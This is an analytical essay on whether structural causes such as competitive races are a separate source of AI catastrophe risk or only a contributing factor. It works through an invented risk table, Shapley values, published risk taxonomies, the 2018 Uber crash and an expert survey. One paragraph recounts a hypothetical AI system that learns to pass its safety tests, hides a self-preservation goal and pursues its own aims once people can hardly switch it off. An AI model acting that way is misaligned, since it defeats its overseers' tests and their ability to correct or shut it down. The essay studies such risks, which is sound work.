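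### Nothing, a lot or a little

If no danger remains without misalignment and misuse, structural causes don't need their own entry in a list of AI catastrophes, because every catastrophe they contribute to already appears under misalignment or misuse. A treaty to slow AI development would then be only a means to alignment and security. People might still need it for a long time, since developers have to align each new model and some people will always mean harm.

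If much of the danger remains without misalignment or misuse, structural conditions are a source of risk in their own right, and almost certainly a factor in other risks too. For example, the same rivalry that frightens two states into a war also pushes their AI companies to cut testing short.

If a little danger remains, structure is again both. An answer of zero is hard to defend if fear of a first strike could start even one catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI, but nobody has measured how far above zero the danger is. Even a small remaining danger would not mean that structure hardly matters.

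### An example with a small residue

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on three causes: misaligned systems (M), people who misuse AI (U), and bad structure (S), such as a race without enforceable rules. All the percentages are invented.

| Causes present | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| M | 2% |
| U | 1% |
| S | 1% |
| M and U | 3% |
| M and S | 14% |
| U and S | 6% |
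| M, U and S | 20% |

The world starts in the bottom row. Under the residual-risk test, removing misalignment (M) and misuse (U) leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, a twentieth of the original 20%. But removing only S lowers the risk to 3%, a fall of 17 points, compared with 14 for removing only M and 6 for removing only U.

In this example, misaligned systems are fairly safe when developers aren't in a hurry, because they find the faults and keep the systems switched off. In a race, developers release the systems. The risks from M alone and S alone add up to 3%, but M and S together produce a 14% risk, so 11 percentage points of the risk require both.

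Removing either M or S eliminates those 11 points, which is why the three reductions add up to 37 points when the total risk is only 20. It is true both that 85% of the risk is structural, because better structure would remove 17 of the 20 points, and that 70% of it comes from misalignment.

### Sharing out the blame

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation, gives shares that do add up to the total. Each cause's share is its average contribution over every order in which the causes could be added, and three causes can be added in six orders.

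| Order of adding the causes | Risk before S | Risk after S | Points S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, M, U | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| S, U, M | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| U, S, M | 1% | 6% | 5 |
| M, S, U | 2% | 14% | 12 |
| M, U, S | 3% | 20% | 17 |
| U, M, S | 3% | 20% | 17 |

The last column adds up to 53, and dividing by six gives about 8.8 for structure. The same calculation gives 7.8 for misalignment and 3.3 for misuse. Structure is therefore the largest of the three causes by this measure, although the test leaves it with only one point.

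The Shapley value splits each joint danger equally among the causes that danger requires. It assigns structure (S) the one point that requires S alone, half of the 11 points that require M and S, half of the 4 that require U and S, and a third of the one point that requires all three.

Critch appealed to the Shapley value in the argument about the production web, but to divide credit for survival rather than blame for catastrophe. Critch expects that if people do survive, it will be mostly because of progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance rather than alignment, and uses the Shapley value to define "mostly because of". Critch didn't give the numbers needed to calculate it. Christiano and Shulman would presumably put much lower figures than Critch in the rows without misalignment.

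An equal split is only a convention, and its result depends on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the 11 points that require M and S require misalignment, a race between companies and a race between states. Counting each race as a separate cause raises structure's share of those points from a half to two-thirds, although the risks themselves are the same.

### Would misalignment be catastrophic without competition?

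If structure counts as a minor source of risk because little risk remains without misalignment and misuse, then misalignment is minor by the same test. In the invented table, misalignment carries a 2% risk when nobody misuses AI and no rival presses anyone to hurry. It does most of its damage in combination with other causes. The three causes acting alone account for only 4 of the 20 percentage points of risk.

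Shulman similarly thinks that, in the real world, competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. A developer without rivals could test a system for years, or decide not to release it. This is compatible with Shulman's view that good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk. In the table, removing misalignment eliminates 14 of the 20 points even though misalignment is not very dangerous on its own.

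But the mirror test probably wouldn't leave zero either. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes a story about a company in which no rival appears. The company tests a new system for known faults and retrains it until it passes. The system learns to pass the tests, but it also acquires a goal of preserving itself. The company releases it in good faith, and it behaves well until people depend on it so heavily that they can hardly switch it off. Then it starts to pursue its own goals.

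Developers also have other reasons to hurry. A company with no competitors may still want profits, and a government may want new medicines for people who are dying now. How much danger would remain depends largely on whether tests can reveal misalignment. If they can, a patient developer will find most problems, but if a misaligned system can pass any test its makers think of, taking more time may only delay its release.

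A danger that requires both competition and misalignment can be reduced by addressing either one. Shulman describes a race in which rogue systems win because their makers avoided the "alignment tax", the competitive disadvantage of making a system aligned. Rules that bind every competitor would stop anyone from getting ahead that way. Reducing the disadvantage would also help, as Critch accepts, because companies would be less tempted to skip alignment. If there were no disadvantage, even a fierce race would give them no reason to skip it.

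### Where published lists put structure

Hendrycks and colleagues list four "risk sources": malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They describe the AI race as the environmental or structural cause. They say competition can lead people to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to AI. When people deploy unsafe AI, structure is mostly a factor in the risk, because the unsafe system does the damage. Structure could be a source of risk if people hand over control to systems that still obey them.

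"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" lists the AI race as one of four sources of risk, but its examples of how the risks interact mostly show the race as a contributing factor. In one example, a company in a hurry spends less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone who means harm gets hold of it. In another, an arms race produces deadlier and more independent weapons, which makes any later loss of control worse. So calling the race a "source" doesn't mean that it would cause a catastrophe without the other three.

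*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts structure in two places. It lists race dynamics and coordination failures as amplifiers, and it makes systemic risks, such as power concentration and mass unemployment, a main category alongside misuse and misalignment because they can happen without any single system behaving badly. This comes close to treating structure as both a source and a factor. The two are connected, because racing also makes systemic risks worse. For example, competition led financial firms to adopt algorithmic trading before there were adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to sudden market crashes.

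Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, by Shah and colleagues, groups risks by what might prevent them. Misuse calls for defences against a hostile user, and misalignment for defences against a hostile AI. Mistakes, in which a system does harm without realising it, call for ordinary safety engineering. In the fourth area, structural risks, "no single agent is at fault", and each risk may need its own solution. Shah and colleagues say these areas overlap and don't cover everything.

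To separate structural risks from mistakes, they also require the cause to extend over a period long enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract it. Gradual loss of control clearly meets this condition. A war that starts from fear in a single night meets it only if its cause is the years of weapons development beforehand. Structural factors also contribute to the risk from AI mistakes, which they think are most likely to do severe harm in settings such as the military, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks.

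Critch and Russell's *TASRA* classifies risks with a decision tree based on accountability, which covers whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they intended it. The production web falls under "diffusion of responsibility", since no single company or developer is accountable for the result. This classification is useful for deciding whom to regulate or sue, but it doesn't show whether the harm required misaligned systems, because many companies can also share responsibility for a disaster in which all their systems were misaligned.

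So none of these lists can replace the residual-risk test. A heading such as "AI race" can cover both the rushed release of a misaligned system and a war between loyal systems, and only the war would still be a risk without misalignment.

### A category or a way of looking?

In their post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, which avoids part of this problem. They suggest asking how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it. In the invented example, the answer to the second question is the 17 points that better structure would remove, whether or not structure is listed as a separate risk.

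They still find two groupings useful. One covers AI risks with structural causes, such as competition that leads developers to trade safety for performance. The other covers risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI makes worse by changing people's incentives, as in the earlier case of exposed launch sites.

The fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, shows how structural causes can contribute to an accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the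 probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

Without the pressure to impress people, the engineers might have left the brake on. But the pressure led to a death only because the car met a situation that it and its driver handled badly. Better engineering, a more attentive driver or different incentives might each have prevented the death, so calling it only an accident or only a structural failure leaves out part of the explanation.

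A much larger disaster of this kind could also count towards the residue, because the car wasn't working against its makers and the engineers didn't want to hurt anyone. The invented table has no column for honest errors, so such a disaster would have to go under S. Adding error as a fourth cause would double the table to sixteen rows and could move some of the blame from structure to error.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger thinks the word "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when people had ample warning and didn't take it seriously enough. The word also seems to excuse the people who developed and released the technology.

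Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan, replied that the word "accident" can have the opposite effect. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Both concerns seem justified, since the Uber engineers were under pressure and also made a choice.

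The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a narrower distinction, between an AI doing what its designers intended and an AI doing something they never wanted. But he agreed that "accident versus misuse" leaves a gap. Two countries might each have an AI that tries to win a war for them, and everyone might die in the crossfire, even though neither AI disobeyed and Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call either country a bad actor. Classifying risks only as accidents or misuse therefore leaves out the kind of catastrophe that the residual-risk test is meant to identify.

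Cases that combine misuse and misalignment are also hard to classify. Rob Bensinger, another participant, would class it as an accident if someone tried to become a dictator using an AI they had failed to align, because their goals made no difference to what the AI did. This rule is workable for sorting cases, but if only a would-be dictator would have built that AI, the label "accident" obscures the fact that stopping the dictator would also have prevented the disaster.

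Clarke later doubted that the concept of structural risk was worth using. Clarke wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture. Naming a risk after whichever is "mostly" to blame doesn't help much if nobody knows what "mostly" means. The invented example supports this complaint, since structure's part in the same 20% risk could be 1, 8.8 or 17 percentage points.

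### What 272 experts said about competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Most of the ratings, including those for severity, came only from experts who knew about the risk being rated.

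On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. They put the chance at about 7% with pragmatic and cost-effective measures. Competitive dynamics also tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity.

"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina met the financial threshold in 2005. Many catastrophes under this definition would therefore fall far short of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The participants were also AI risk specialists rather than forecasters with a proven record, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

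The description of competitive dynamics that the experts read was mostly that of a risk factor. It said that a race increases the risk that developers "release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts then had to estimate how likely this factor was to cause a catastrophe, as if it were a source. Their 16.6% is therefore probably closer in meaning to the 17 points that better structure removes in the invented example than to the 1 point that remains in the test. (The similarity of the two numbers is a coincidence.)

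The same disaster could also be counted under several risks. If a company in a race released a misaligned system that could design weapons, an expert might reasonably count the result under competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from different risks are likely to be correlated, and they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one would happen. Adding the 24 figures together would therefore be meaningless.

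Power centralisation doesn't require misaligned systems or malicious people, so it is closer to a structural source of risk. The study's experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new measures and 11% with them. The estimate started slightly higher than the one for competitive dynamics and fell less. We would expect this if competition does harm mainly through unsafe systems, which safety measures can catch, while power can become concentrated even when the systems are safe.

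The evidence for this is weak. Different experts may have rated the two risks, and the 95% confidence intervals for the estimates without new measures overlap almost completely (12.0–21.6% and 12.1–24.8%). Participants may also have imagined different measures, because the study described them only briefly. To apply the residual-risk test in a survey, researchers would have to ask the same people about all eight combinations in the table, including those in which every AI system is aligned.

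### What changes for research and policy

If structure is only a factor, the obvious policy is to stop competition from lowering safety standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where companies also gain a lot from being first. They seldom compete by skimping on safety, because they can't sell a drug without extensive testing and may face huge legal claims if it harms people. Similar rules for AI could make the race much less dangerous without ending it, but they wouldn't stop a war between states whose systems had passed every test.

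If structure is also a source of risk, governments need institutions that deal with the rivalry itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say these require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring whether anyone crosses them, and the political means to punish those who do. They think the main obstacle within a country is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. Between countries, the rules also have no overarching authority to impose them. They recommend bringing more historians and social scientists into AI policy, since many of them study how bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them.

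Alignment research can still help with structural problems. Shah and colleagues point out that if developers learn to align a model to any target, governments can require models to meet standards that are too vague to write as precise rules. But people still have to agree on the standards and enforce them. The experts in the Delphi study gave the main responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other standard-setters. Saeri and colleagues worry that competition could weaken both groups' efforts by putting cautious developers at a disadvantage and giving developers a reason to press governments for looser rules.

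Deciding what to fund also requires a guess about which problems other people will solve. In the invented example, better structure removes 17 points of risk if misalignment and misuse are both present, but only 5 if someone has already solved alignment. Solving alignment removes 14 points at first, but only 2 after structure has improved. Critch and Christiano could therefore agree on every number in the table and still give a new researcher different advice. Critch expects technology companies to work hard on alignment because they want their products to do what they ask, so he thinks an additional researcher can usually do more good by working on cooperation. Christiano thinks progress on alignment is easier.

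The best investment also depends on cost. Suppose the same amount of money could buy either a 10% chance of fixing structure or a 20% chance of solving alignment. Spending it on structure would lower the expected risk from 20% to 18.3%, while spending it on alignment would lower it to 17.2%. Alignment would be the better investment, even though a complete fix for structure would remove more risk.

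There is also a case for working on both, since either effort might fail. An effort to fix structure with an even chance of success would reduce the expected risk to 11.5%, and an alignment effort with the same chance would reduce it to 13%. If both were under way and neither affected the other's chance of success, the expected risk would be 7.5%.
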